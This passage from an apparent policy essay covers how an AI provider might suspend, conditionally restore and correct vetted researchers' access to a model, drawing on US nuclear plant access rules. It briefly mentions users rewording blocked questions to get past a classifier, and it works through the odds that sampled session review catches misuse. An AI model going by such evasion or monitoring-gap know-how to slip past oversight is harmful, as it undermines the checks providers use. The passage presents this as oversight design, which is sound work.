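The supervisor should be someone who took no part in the breach. Every set of conditions also needs a review date, because a temporary restriction can become permanent if nobody remembers to lift it.

### A schedule of 30, 90 and 180 days

Suppose the virologist knowingly lets two visiting students use the vetted login for a project on growing viruses. Their questions were harmless, but the provider had never vetted them. After a 10-day suspension, access could return as follows:

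| Day | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Restores access for the vaccine project but blocks help with growing viruses. Issues separate logins, names a supervisor and has a reviewer read every session |
| 30 | Checks that only approved people have used the logins, then lifts the block on growing viruses |
| 90 | Ends the supervisor's monthly reports. The reviewer still reads every session on growing viruses, but only one in ten of the others |
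| 180 | Ends the remaining conditions and confirms this in writing |

If a reviewer confirms another breach, a senior manager could extend the conditions once, for up to 90 days, or the provider could begin revoking access. If the provider misses a review date, the conditions due to end that day should still end. The six-month period is shorter than the year for a conditional clearance because the provider can see how the laboratory uses the model from the first day, whereas a contractor may need a year to pay off debts.

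Reading a sample of sessions catches frequent misuse much more reliably than occasional misuse. If a researcher makes one forbidden request a month, a reviewer who reads one session in ten has only a 27% chance of seeing any of them between day 90 and day 180. With ten such requests a month, each in a separate session, the chance is 96%. The reviewer should therefore keep reading every session on the topic that led to the suspension.

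### When the conditions aren't working

Restoring access was premature if the virologist shares the login again, rewords blocked questions to get them past the classifier, or turns out to have lied in the appeal. Another flag on approved vaccine work or a supervisor's resignation doesn't show that access was restored too soon. If the supervisor resigns, the laboratory only needs a new one.

Conditions can also be pointless. A new identity check doesn't help if a virologist asked dangerous questions under their own name. Blocking a topic achieves little if the laboratory can get equally good answers from another company's model. A supervisor may sign every monthly report without checking it, so the provider could occasionally ask the supervisor who was using a particular login on a particular afternoon.

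ClearanceJobs quotes DCSA as saying that it requires no additional reports from people with conditional clearances or from their managers, because it relies on its continuous vetting system. Automated checks may find a new arrest or an unpaid debt, but they are less likely to show whether someone attended counselling.

### How a denial spreads between nuclear plants

Restoring access at one provider may not be enough, because providers share what they find. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described sharing intelligence on the operations it had disrupted with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In one case in the report, attackers used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A shared warning that identified only the account would have implicated the key's owner, who was a victim.

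The US nuclear industry has shared access records for decades. Its plants use a common database, the Personnel Access Data System, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014) sets out how they should run it. When a plant denies a worker access, it records the date in the database, along with the name of the company that holds the details. It must also notify every other plant where the worker has active access.

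A worker denied access at one plant can't enter the protected area of any other, even for a short visit with an escort. The institute's rules require plants to check visitors against the database at least once a day.

The worker can challenge the denial under section 73.56 of the federal nuclear regulations, which governs access to plants. The plant's operator must explain its grounds, let the worker add information and arrange an impartial review by managers. If the worker asks in writing, the operator must promptly hand over all the information behind the denial, though it can remove the names of sources. The worker has no access to the plant during the review.

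Workers who already had access and lose that review can usually request a second one under the industry rules. It goes to a panel of three: someone chosen by the plant, someone representing the worker and an independent reviewer. The plant must accept the majority's decision unless doing so would break the regulations. The worker pays half the cost, a rule that an AI provider shouldn't copy. The panel can't hear cases that are still under investigation or that involve drugs, alcohol or medical issues.

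If the worker wins either review, the plant must update its records and delete or correct anything the review found inaccurate. Even if the first plant refuses to reconsider, another plant can examine the circumstances of the denial and decide that the worker is now trustworthy.

The regulation has milder rules for temporary withdrawals. A plant may have to withdraw access because a background check is late, or while it carries out a re-evaluation that is outside the worker's control. It must tell the other plants, but it can't record the withdrawal as a denial. If the check turns out well, the plant must immediately remove anything that links the worker to the withdrawal, and later employers in the industry can't require the worker to disclose it. An AI provider should treat a suspension the same way if it ends without a finding of misconduct.

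The nuclear system also has weaknesses. Adverse information about a worker must be shared on the day it is discovered with any plant where the worker has access, but the regulation sets no such deadline for favorable information. The institute's list of what plants must share about a denial doesn't include whether the worker is challenging it.

The denial can also outlast the evidence for it. The industry rules require plants to keep denials since 1997 identifiable, but the regulation requires them to keep the supporting records for only five years, or until any legal proceedings finish. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026) proposes reducing the five years to three. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to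 reactor regulations under the same executive order. A shorter period protects workers' privacy, but it could leave someone with an old denial and no file to challenge.

### Correcting what AI providers share

If a provider has already put a researcher's name on a shared list, or the danger is too urgent to wait until the appeal is over before doing so, it should mark the entry "contested" on the day the researcher appeals. Another provider could then check the researcher's activity on its own service, but it shouldn't withdraw access because of the entry alone.

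Every entry should also identify who made the original finding. Suppose provider A reports the virologist, and provider B bans them because of the report. If A's appeal panel then hears about B's ban, the panel may mistake it for independent confirmation, although both decisions are based on the same 20 questions.

| Outcome | What other providers should see | When they delete the entry |
|---|---|---|
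| The appeal is pending | The allegation, its source and the word "contested" | They replace it when the appeal ends |
| The researcher wins | A correction notice | Within five working days |
| Access returns on conditions | The breach, the conditions and their end date | When the conditions end |
| The panel upholds the revocation | The exact finding, without speculation about motive | After three years, unless a reviewer confirms new misconduct |

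These periods are suggestions. Three years gives other providers time to notice a repeat offender, without letting one false application affect a doctoral student's entire career. The provider should keep the supporting file for as long as the shared entry exists.

The provider needs a list of everyone it told so that it can send them corrections. Each recipient should confirm that it has deleted the entry, reconsider any decision based on the entry, and forward the correction to anyone it told. The provider should tell the researcher which companies have confirmed. The law may require an authority to keep its records, but the provider can ask it to attach the correction.

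Another provider may still refuse access for its own reasons, but it should be able to justify the refusal without relying on the withdrawn finding.

Deleting cleared suspensions could hide a user who keeps breaking the rules and explaining it away, but most users with repeated flags would be legitimate. Even if the hypothetical detector's false flags fell at random, about 60 legitimate users would get at least two in a year, and the whole programme has only 5 dangerous users. The provider can keep anonymous totals to measure its mistakes, and give the researcher a copy of the outcome in case they need it later.

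### Making up for lost time

A correction doesn't give the virologist back the days without access. The provider can offer four remedies at little cost:

- **A refund.** The laboratory shouldn't pay for vetted access it couldn't use.
- **A longer grant.** If access was due to end in June and the suspension lasted 11 days, the provider adds at least 11 days. It should add more if the laboratory had to restart an experiment.
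- **Preserved data.** The provider keeps the laboratory's files, conversations and unfinished tasks. If it retired the model during the suspension, it should let the laboratory use the old version long enough to finish its analysis, because results from two versions may not be comparable.
- **A letter to the institution.** The virologist can show it to a head of department or a funder.

The provider should give the refund and the extra days automatically whenever a suspension ends without a finding of misconduct. If these depended on reviewers admitting an error, the reviewers would have a reason not to admit it. A laboratory with a larger loss, such as a missed grant, could make a separate claim.

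The letter should be specific enough to end any rumours:

> On 7 December we suspended your colleague's access to our vetted model while we checked 20 requests. We have confirmed that the requests were part of the approved vaccine project and that your colleague did nothing wrong. We restored full access on 11 December. We ask you not to count this suspension against your colleague in any decision about employment or funding. We had told two other companies about the suspension, and both have confirmed that they deleted the information.

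The researcher should see the letter first and decide who receives it. If the head of department never knew about the suspension, the researcher may prefer to keep it that way.
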